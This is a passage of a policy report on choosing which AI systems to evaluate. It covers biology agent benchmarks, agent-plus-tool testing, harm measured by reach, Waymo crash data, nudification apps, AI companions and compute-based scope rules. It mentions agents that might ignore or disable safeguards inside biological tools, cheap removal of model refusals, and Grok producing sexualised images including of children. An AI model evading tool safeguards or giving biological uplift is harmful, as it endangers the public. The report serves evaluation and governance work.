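Gemini 3 Pro was the only agent to achieve a perfect score at least once on each of the eight practical tasks. That is much easier than completing the project in one go. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of that by multiplying the success rates for the individual tasks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded every time on four of the eight, so only its rates on the other four lower the result:

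0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

So the agent would get everything right in about one attempt in 37, or 2.7% of the time. This figure is low mainly because the agent succeeded only three times in ten on two tasks that required biological judgement. But a person working with it could correct its mistakes or ask it to try again, and a design might be usable without a perfect score at every step. The 2.7% is therefore a better guide to what the agent could do alone than to what it could help somebody else do.

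Open-weight models did worse overall, often because they stopped early. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes ended a task without using any tools. Excluding those runs raised Kimi K2's score for running the design tool from 0.48 to 0.96 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.29 to 0.97. The higher scores are rough because they probably come from only about five and three runs, respectively. Still, they suggest that a simple scaffold that keeps the model working might remove much of the gap on that task. Such a scaffold would not have helped Kimi K2 much with choosing designs, where its score was still only 0.17 after excluding the early stops.

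Seven of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused every task, so ABLE could not measure their capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best performers, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused everything. The older model was therefore more useful to someone who wanted help with this project, which is a good reason to keep testing older models for as long as people can use them.

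ABLE also leaves out some of the hardest parts of such a project. The testers installed the tools in advance, and nobody made the proteins. The models it tested are also old by now. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off and found that they exceeded every expert score on its knowledge tests. Their results on agent tasks were strong but less conclusive.

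### Choosing which combinations to test

ABLE implies that evaluators may need to test a general model together with a specialised one. The protein tool supplies design ability that the language model may lack, and the language model supplies the knowledge a user needs to operate the tool. Low-risk results for each alone would not show that the combination is low-risk.

Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of seven agents, found that the agents could manage the initial steps of choosing and operating biological tools, and recommended testing their design abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026, recommends evaluating agents and tools together. It distinguishes the danger that agents may let less skilled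 people use existing tools from the danger that they may help experts design something that neither the experts nor the tools could have produced before.

No programme can test every agent with each of more than a thousand tools, but evaluators can use the Index to narrow the choice. Pairing five agents with the 13 Red tools gives 65 combinations, which would still be a lot of work to test but is a manageable list to choose from. At least one of the agents should be an open-weight model with its refusals removed, because evaluators can't measure what a tool adds if every agent refuses.

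To see what the specialised model contributes, testers can give an agent the same tasks with and without it:

contribution of the tool = (score of the agent with the tool) − (score of the agent alone)

Evaluators can measure an agent's contribution by comparing people who use the tool with the agent's help to people who use it without that help. ABLE tested experts without AI and agents without people, so its scores cannot show how much better a person would do with an agent. Cai and colleagues propose this comparison as future work.

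Restrictions on a tool need the same kind of test. The Forum warns that an agent might ignore or disable safeguards inside a biological tool, or use published papers and open-source software to recreate parts of the tool that its developer kept private. If so, a developer who tests only whether a person can get past the restrictions will overestimate how well they work.

### Fields in which specialised systems lead

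A specialised system can be the best available in its field without appearing on a general index. For example, Google DeepMind released a hurricane model in 2025 that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center used during that year's season. It was among the most accurate models that season at predicting storms' paths.

Testing the leading chatbot would not show evaluators how good AI has become at forecasting hurricanes. They also wouldn't need to build a new test, because forecasters already compare the predictions for each storm with what happened and with the official forecast. There is no equivalent test for dangerous capabilities in biology. Nobody can safely find out whether a harmful design works, so evaluators have to rely on computer predictions and harmless substitutes.

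Narrower tools can also beat broader ones within biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that purpose-built tools still outperformed large biological foundation models on specific tasks, and that the foundation models struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations. A programme that tested only the largest biological model could therefore miss more capable specialised tools, as could one that tested only the largest language model.

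### Whether general models will make separate tests unnecessary

Some evidence suggests that general models will take over this work. The language models in the Peking study generated plausible proteins without specialised tools, and GPT-5.5 now scores higher on biology knowledge than the experts SecureBio tested. Chan and colleagues also cite a case in which Claude autonomously designed new proteins to bind to chosen targets, and laboratory experiments confirmed that they did. If one general model could do everything the specialised tools do, testing that model thoroughly would cover their capabilities too.

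A general model can complete a biological task by operating specialised tools, as the agents in ABLE did, so those tools still matter. If a better protein model comes out, the same agent may become more dangerous without any change to its own weights. Comparing the agent's scores with and without the tool would show how much the tool contributes. If that contribution fell to nearly zero and stayed there through several releases, a programme could reasonably stop testing the tool. Purpose-built tools still lead on specific tasks, so the evidence so far does not support stopping.

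Another objection is that specialised tools are hard to use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many of them require knowledge of both biology and computing, including how to prepare data, write scripts and interpret technical output. That limits who can misuse them. Even among ABLE's experts, those with hands-on experience of such tools averaged 0.94 on the task of running one, while those without it averaged 0.72, although with only 11 people the difference could be due to chance.

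The objection was stronger before agents could operate the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' average on the same task, so a user may no longer need that skill. However, Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. By contrast, in a 2026 study of computer tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A high score on ABLE is therefore better evidence that AI has made the computer work easier than evidence that a novice could carry out the whole project. Skilled people with a laboratory have fewer obstacles left, so a programme concerned about them has more reason to test the tools directly.

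### Publishing results without helping attackers

A ranking of the most dangerous biological tools would help someone who wanted to misuse one. The risk is greater than with a hosted chatbot, because many of the tools are free to download and have no safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that access to many commercial tools is already restricted, and that open tools from universities and research institutes are the greater concern.

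Evaluators differ in how much they publish. The Index does not name its 57 tools, an omission that Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a deliberate precaution. Cai and colleagues withheld the virus, the property they asked the agents to change and the details of the scoring. RAND plans to publish summaries from its observatory and share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. The Peking researchers released both their benchmark of harmful requests and a filter to block such requests. In their tests, the filter reduced every model's score to 0.5% or less. Releasing both helps developers protect their models, but it also gives everyone access to the harmful requests.

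Because of this secrecy, an outside researcher cannot check whether the Index rated a particular tool correctly, and a university cannot look up whether the software on its servers is rated Red. RAND's planned calculator would help with the second problem by letting developers enter a tool's characteristics and get an estimate of its risk.

Programmes can also decide in advance what they will do with a bad result. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* proposes linking each test to a threshold and to the action that follows if a model crosses it. An evaluator could then tell the developer and the relevant government which threshold a tool had crossed. It could publish the method and the number of tools that failed, without naming the tools. Independent reviewers with access to the full results could check the individual ratings.

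## Measuring the effects of systems in wide use

Tests show what a system can do, or how it behaves in a particular situation. The harm it causes in a year also depends on how many people use it and how often. A widely used model that rarely goes wrong can cause more total harm than a riskier one with few users.

### How reach multiplies a small risk

Reach means how many people or organisations use a system, how often, and for what. In its simplest form the calculation is:

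expected harm = users × uses per user × harm rate per use × severity

The following two systems are invented. Their harms are equally severe, so severity drops out of the comparison.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 million | 500 million |
| Uses per user per week | 10 | 10 |
| Total uses per week | 20 million | 5 billion |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10 million uses | 1 in 50 million uses |
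| Harms per week | 2 | 100 |

System B is five times safer per use than System A, but it has 250 times as many users, so it does fifty times as much harm in total. Its harm rate would have to fall to one in 2.5 billion uses for it to do no more harm than System A.

System A would do more damage than System B if each of its harms were more than 50 times as bad. The formula is therefore not a reason to skip testing frontier models for catastrophic misuse. If a frontier model had a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack a million times as bad as one of System B's harms, the expected damage would equal 10,000 of those harms a year, compared with the 5,200 that System B causes. But the 1% would be a judgement with no record to check it against, whereas somebody could in principle count System B's harms.

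A single harm rate also treats every use alike, although a homework question and a conversation with someone in crisis carry very different risks. Where the data allow, it is better to calculate the harm from each kind of use separately and add up the results. The formula also gives the total harm, not the difference from the harm that would have occurred without the system. Driverless cars will have more crashes as they drive more miles, but the roads will get safer if those miles replace more dangerous human driving.

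### Which models people use

To compare frontier and sub-frontier models in this way, an evaluator needs to know how much use each model gets. Surveys usually ask about products, but one product can run on several models, as Fable does for biology questions. For example, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

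Between April and November 2026, requests from OpenAI's business customers rose 1.4-fold overall and 3.5-fold for large reasoning models. If both figures cover the same users, the large models' share of requests grew 2.5-fold. A share can't exceed 100%, so the large models had at most 40% of requests in April, and other models handled at least 60%. The large models' share in November could be anything up to 100%. For example, a 10% share in April would mean 25% in November. This estimate is rough and covers only one company. It also leaves out people who use the free service, who may mostly get a different model.

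Each way of measuring use favours some models over others:

- The default model in a free service probably reaches the most people, but a count of users doesn't show how much they rely on it.
- Token counts measure the volume of text. They give a lot of weight to agents that work for hours, and little to short conversations in which someone asks for medical advice.
- Downloads of open-weight models say little about use. One company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, while a hobbyist can download ten models and use none of them.

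An evaluation programme with access to developers should ask them how many weekly users and requests each model version has, and which model free users get by default. Without this information, the programme can tell that a product is widely used but not which model to test.

### Waymo's safety record

Driving has unusually good outcome data for a specialised system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company reached that figure as follows:

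1. It counted its injury crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, whoever was at fault, and divided them by the miles driven. The result was 0.67 per million miles.
2. It took police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.
3. It raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This gave 3.77 per million miles.
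4. It compared the two rates: 1 − 0.67/3.77 = 0.82.

Over 271.3 million miles, the difference comes to 841 fewer injury crashes. The allowance for unreported crashes improves the result slightly. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo has an interest in a favourable result, but it publishes the underlying data, so outside researchers can repeat the calculation.

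The results varied widely around the average. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounted for about 30% of the miles but 59% of the crashes avoided, mainly because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers there is so high. Expansion into cities with safer human drivers could lower the overall reduction even if the cars drove just as well. Waymo also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

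The comparison doesn't cover freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The state's regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard". California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

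Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so adding freeways to the crash data would not have revealed this problem. Finding it requires looking at dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In June, CNN looked and found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or made other dangerous manoeuvres, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated. Hundreds of incidents over so many miles could be a low rate, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often human drivers do the same things, which police crash records don't include. The evidence supports both the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets and the regulator's decision about freeways.

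Outcome data for almost any AI system has two further limits. Waymo combines results from all its software versions, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few crashes to compare. The combined results therefore can't show whether a recent update made the cars worse at something. Waymo also says that its 271 million miles are still too few for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths, so outcome data will be of little help with harms rarer than fatal crashes.

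### Image tools and "nudification"

"Nudification" tools alter a picture of a real person so that the person appears naked. Such a tool doesn't have to write, reason or plan, so a general benchmark would not measure what it can do. It can still seriously harm the person in the picture.

Apps that make fake nudes are easy to find. Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to ‘nudify’ apps despite banning them* (2026) reports that investigators found 18 such apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's. Together, the apps had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. The investigators' own report, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, adds that Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after learning of the findings. Many other apps can also make fake nudes but don't advertise it in the stores. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* found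 that most face-swapping apps could produce them, and that the unsafe ones had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store.

Neither download figure is an estimate of the number of victims. Many people install a face-swapping app for a joke and never make a sexual image. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* also found that some advertised services failed to deliver the promised images, apparently because scammers had joined the trade. But one user can make images of a whole school class, and websites that make these images require no download. A count of images made, or of people depicted, would measure the harm much better.

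An estimate of the number of images exists for one system, Grok, a general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 22,000 involved children, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. "Sexualised" is a broader category than nudity, and the images that caused the outcry included one of a Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini, so the total doesn't show how many images were of the most serious kind. Grok produced these images because it could edit pictures, its safeguards allowed the requests, and it was available on a large social network, not because of its skill at mathematics or coding.

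The EU's ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, applies to both specialised and general systems. The legal text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers any AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the deal lawmakers reached in May covered systems sold to generate such material and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. A developer can therefore break the law with a general model it never meant for this use. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

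Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes has barely begun. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank's count that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps on their services. The Commission also offers a complaint tool for systems supervised by its AI Office. Complaints may well increase once people know about the tool, even if fewer people are making the images. To judge whether the ban works, researchers would need to compare visits, payments and images before and after it.

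An evaluator can test such a system cheaply with a synthetic face or a picture of a consenting adult. The test would show whether the safeguards work, and evaluators could use usage figures to decide which apps to test first.

### AI companions and loneliness

Image tools clearly cause harm, though its extent is uncertain. Researchers can count the users of AI companions but don't know whether the companions cause any harm, or how much.

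The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend, 68% had asked it for advice, and 93% had at least one friend they mostly saw in person. After adjustment for other factors, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*.

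The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 70% higher odds do not mean a 70% higher chance. If, for illustration, 25% of the other young people were very lonely, their odds would be 0.25/0.75, or one third. Odds 70% higher would be 0.57, which corresponds to 36% of companion users, or 11 more very lonely people in every 100.

If AI caused the whole difference, it would account for all 11, but if lonely people simply turn to AI more often, it would account for none of them and might even be helping. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also lead people both to feel lonely and to talk to chatbots. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that the researchers say their findings can't distinguish these explanations. Across hundreds of millions of users, the estimated number of people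 harmed could therefore range from zero to tens of millions.

The sample consisted of 15,925 interviews, and in 14 of the 16 countries the participants were not randomly selected, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). The percentages may therefore be wrong for young people in general, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would not correct that.

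Studies that follow the same people over time give somewhat better evidence about cause, because they can show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The results suggested that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and that using them may then make people lonelier. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports more than 2,000 participants but overstates the evidence by presenting the finding as settled. An event that changes both chatbot use and loneliness could produce the same pattern, although the researchers did track major life events.

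None of this can be traced to a particular model, since Gallup asked about "AI" and many people use general chatbots for company. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, which shows this use of general chatbots, also found that 67% of those who used AI socially had consulted it about health and lifestyle and 41% about money. A programme that looked for these effects only in apps sold as companions would miss much of the use.

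### Incident reports, field trials and use logs

Surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to say. Researchers can also collect incident reports, run trials in everyday settings, or study records of what people did with a system.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Which harms occur, and how | Harms that nobody notices or reports |
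| Field trials | Whether access to a system causes a change | Rare harms and slow effects |
| Use logs | What people ask for, and how often | What happens after the conversation |

Incident reports are good at revealing kinds of harm that testers had not thought of. They are much worse at measuring frequency, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harm rate per use × share of harms reported

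Suppose two systems each generate 100 reports of harm. People used the first a billion times and reported half of its harms, so it caused 200, or one in 5 million uses. People used the second 100 million times and reported a tenth of its harms, so it caused 1,000, or one in 100,000 uses. The second system caused fifty times as many harms per use, even though both generated the same number of reports.

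Waymo can measure most of the terms in this equation. It records its miles, its sensors detect collisions, and the law requires it to report those collisions. A chatbot company can count conversations, but it has no comparable way to detect when one leaves someone lonelier. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, even the developer doesn't know how often they use it.

Incident reports are also hard to connect to a model. The victim of a fake image may never learn which app made it, and the app may run on another company's model. A chatbot user may know the product's name but not which model it used that day. A useful report would therefore record the model version, the tools it could use and the safeguards in place, and the company would often have to supply those details.

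A field trial can test whether a system causes an effect. Researchers give the system to a random half of the participants and later compare the two groups, so any difference larger than chance would explain should come from the system. For AI companions, they could measure loneliness after several months. They would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% in the share of participants with high loneliness. That is feasible, but the control group may use other chatbots in the meantime, which would make the effect look smaller. Volunteers may also differ from the people at greatest risk, and no trial of that size could detect a harm that occurs once in 10 million uses.

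Usage logs can correct what people say about their own use. Researchers at Stanford University studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service on which people design and talk to chatbot characters. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), fewer than 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but in more than 80% of the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the user was looking for emotional or social support. A survey question about motives would have badly underestimated this kind of use. But logs may be unrepresentative, because people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Logs also raise privacy concerns, and companies can decide which researchers see them.

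### Whether this is capability evaluation

Measuring crash rates and loneliness is by definition impact measurement rather than capability evaluation, because both depend on users, roads and laws as well as on the system. Waymo similarly describes its crash statistics as a check after the fact, and uses a separate process to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

Separating capability evaluation from the measurement of effects prevents mistaken inferences from one to the other. A model with no record of misuse may still be able to help with an attack that nobody has tried, and a test that finds a dangerous capability doesn't show how many people will use it. The methods also need different data and skills, so a laboratory that is good at cyber evaluations isn't necessarily able to run a trial on loneliness.

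The distinction doesn't justify leaving widely used models untested before release. Testers can examine their behaviour and safeguards in advance, and the models' reach is a good reason to do so. A law could also use reach to decide which models must be tested. But testers can't detect very rare harms by sampling ordinary conversations. If n tests produce no harm, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that System B's rate is no higher than one in 50 million, a tester would need about 150 million conversations without harm.

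Usage data can make the task manageable. Suppose logs showed that all of System B's harms arose in one type of conversation, such as conversations with people in acute distress, and that this type made up one in a thousand of the total. The harm rate within that group would be one in 50,000, and about 150,000 harmless test conversations would be enough. Testers could run that many automatically, provided that they had identified the right conversations from the logs and the simulated users behaved like real ones. If a developer keeps such logs to itself, outside testers have to guess which conversations to simulate.

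## Writing the rule that decides what gets tested

A scope rule is the criterion that a law or an evaluation programme uses to decide which systems to test. Possible criteria include reach, training compute, capability compared with rival models, leadership in a particular field, and use. The choice has legal consequences in Europe, where the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

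Five invented systems show what each rule would catch:

- A new frontier model, the best general-purpose model available, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. It has 20,000 business customers in the EU.
- An open-weight model took 3 × 10^25 operations and is five months behind the frontier. Nobody knows how many people use it.
- A small model took about 10^24 operations and is 14 months behind. Its developer distilled it from a larger model that testers had already examined, which means training it on the larger model's answers. It has 3,000 business customers in the EU.
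- A protein design tool took 2 × 10^23 operations, mostly on protein sequences. It is the best tool for its task, and a few thousand researchers use it.
- An image generator took 10^24 operations. It has 50 million users, including 15,000 businesses in the EU, but several rivals make better images.

| Rule | Frontier model | Open-weight model | Distilled model | Protein design tool | Image generator |
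|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, over 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| California, over 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US order of 2023 (rescinded) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Within a year of the best general model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Best in any field | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| At least 10,000 EU business users | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| EU high-risk uses | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | No | No |

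### Training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two training-compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced, and the developer must evaluate it for systemic risks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this second threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%. The developer can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

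The distilled model escapes because most of the computation went into its parent. The guidelines count six operations per parameter for each training token, as in the estimate for ESM3. If the small model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, training took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

The developer must also count the computation used to produce any private training data. If a parent model with 200 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 4 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^24. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent, which could be hundreds of times larger. When one company makes both models, the small one might still count as a later stage of the large one, because the Commission treats a company's further work on a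 model as part of the same life cycle. The guidelines don't make clear when this applies to distillation.

Modified models leave a similar gap. Someone who alters another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the open-weight model in the example, that threshold would be 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so the person who removed them would have no duty to test the result.

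*California SB 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It covers only models with broad training data and general output, so a protein design tool would not qualify however much compute it used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their approach to assessing catastrophic risks and summarise the results for each new frontier model, while smaller developers need only report basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

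Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. In the final text, they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They added that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which could require another law.

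The United States once set a separate limit for biology in Executive Order 14110, of October 2023: 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the 10^26 for general models. Developers above either limit had to report to the government, including on the results of their safety tests. The order would have covered the protein design tool in the example and the largest version of ESM3, but not ESM3's small downloadable version, which was probably trained with less than a tenth of the operations in the lower limit.

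Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025. They warn that focusing on the misuse of advanced capabilities can sideline present harms, including those involving smaller specialised tools.

A fixed limit covers more models each year as training runs grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's limit within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher limit to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising the limit to 10^26 would cover fewer models, but it would also exclude the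 open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

The EU and California limits also leave out the computation a model uses to answer, which is a growing source of capability, although they do count reinforcement learning.

### Capability compared with other models

A rule can refer to capability directly. The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, quote that definition and propose a similar one for independent audits of leading developers. Theirs includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. If S(m) is a model's score and B(t) is the best score at time t, both definitions amount roughly to

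S(m) > B(t − 12 months).

The open-weight model in the example qualifies easily. The leading real open-weight models would too, since recent estimates put them about three to ten months behind the frontier.

The definitions differ on models with one dangerous strength. The Forum accepts either general benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking could qualify. Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks, but acknowledge that some systems that score poorly on them are still dangerous. They suggest that a programme could add separate thresholds for particular risks.

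Both definitions drop models that are still dangerous as the frontier advances. A model that only matches the best of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would fall out of scope in April 2027, although it could still find the same software flaws. If progress stopped, no new model could beat the best of a year earlier, and the Forum's definition would eventually cover nothing. The EU's presumption uses a fixed number, but the legal test behind it also moves, because the European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change.

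Adding a fixed danger level solves this. Let S_k(m) be the model's score on a test for risk k, and let d_k be the score at which experts think the capability becomes dangerous. A model is then in scope if

S(m) > B(t − 12 months), or S_k(m) ≥ d_k for any risk k.

A dangerous model now stays in scope as long as people can use it. Experts can raise d_k if defences improve, for example once companies have fixed the flaws that models at that level can find. The drawback is that somebody must run at least a short test to find out whether the rule applies.

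Some definitions of "frontier AI" cannot be used to decide which models to test. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, find no agreed meaning of the term. One of the definitions they list covers highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities". A testing rule based on that definition would be circular, because testing is how people find out which models have those capabilities.

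### Leadership in a field

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is unusual in counting specialised systems as frontier AI. Its definition covers models at the frontier of capability in "general-purpose or specialized domains", together with agents and robots built on them, and sets no compute limit. It adds that the core of such a system is typically a model with high-level abilities across many tasks, so it is unclear how narrow a system can be and still qualify.

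This definition sets the subject of a report, so it doesn't need to specify what counts as a domain or who decides which system leads. A scope rule would have to specify both. Biology has one leader if it is a single domain, but at least eight if each of the eight categories in the Global Risk Index is a domain.

A rule that covers only the best tool in each field would include the best hurricane forecaster, which needs no test for dangerous capabilities. It would leave out the second-best protein design tool, which might be nearly as dangerous as the best and easier to obtain. A better rule would list the fields in which a capable tool could do serious harm and cover every tool above a set level of capability in those fields. The Index's Red ratings already provide a starting point for biology.

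### Reach and use

The AI Act lets the Commission bring in models below the compute limit by designating them, with reach as one of the criteria. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results and number of registered end users. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

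The image generator meets that criterion, and at 10^24 operations it is large enough to count as general-purpose. But even after a model passes 10,000 business users, the Commission must still decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, a developer could argue that popularity alone is not enough. The protein design tool is harder to include, because it produces neither language nor images. The Commission would first have to accept that the tool is unusually general, as Qureshi and colleagues argued for ESM3.

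Developers usually learn a new product's reach only after release, so a rule based on reach is better at triggering repeat tests than first tests. Updates to an established product are an exception, because the developer can know their reach in advance. The image generator's next version, for example, could have 50 million users on its first day.

A rule based on use covers systems that a rule based on capability would miss. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. A simple program that ranks CVs can fall under these rules, while a frontier model comes under them only when somebody builds it into such a product. Even then, the tests cover how well the product works for hiring, not whether the model can help with a cyberattack. In the example, the protein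 design tool and the image generator have no listed use, although the ban on "nudification" systems gives the image generator's developer a separate reason to test its safeguards.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October 2026 they had published only one standard. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission issued draft guidance in May on which systems count as high-risk.

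California's law contains a useful checklist for choosing among these rules. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two but is hard for outsiders to check. Capability is easier to check when outsiders have access to the model, but nobody knows it for certain before training ends. Only the company knows its reach, and how a system is used may depend on what customers do later. A programme meant to cover all three kinds of system therefore needs several rules, any one of which can bring a system in.

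### Objections to covering more systems

Broader rules would need more evaluators than exist. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Suppose 300 of them worked in teams of five and each evaluation took 20 working days, the minimum the EU's code generally considers appropriate. Each team could complete 11 evaluations in a 220-day year, so the 60 teams could complete 660. If each model needed evaluations for four kinds of risk, the teams could cover 165 models a year, provided they did nothing else. By comparison, the Global Risk Index found more than a thousand tools in biology alone.

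This is a good argument against testing everything in full, but a much weaker one against a short automated screen. In AISI's cyber tests, running a model on a narrow task cost between $0.28 and about $15, and one team can reuse the same tasks for many models. The number of evaluators can also grow if the law creates steady demand for their work. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that this demand may encourage auditors to "churn out" poor audits, so growth would also need quality standards.

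Testing requirements might also hurt small developers. Brundage and colleagues think start-ups without the capacity for even a basic audit might decide not to launch their products. A $1 million test would use 20% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $5 million, but only 0.2% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million.

Exempting small developers from testing altogether would be risky, because a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its system is, and some of the most worrying biological tools come from universities. A public programme can pay for the tests instead, and can run open-weight models without the developer's help. Small developers would then only have to supply facts they already know, such as the training data and intended use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting regulators with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions, which would help when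 a rule covers an obviously harmless system.

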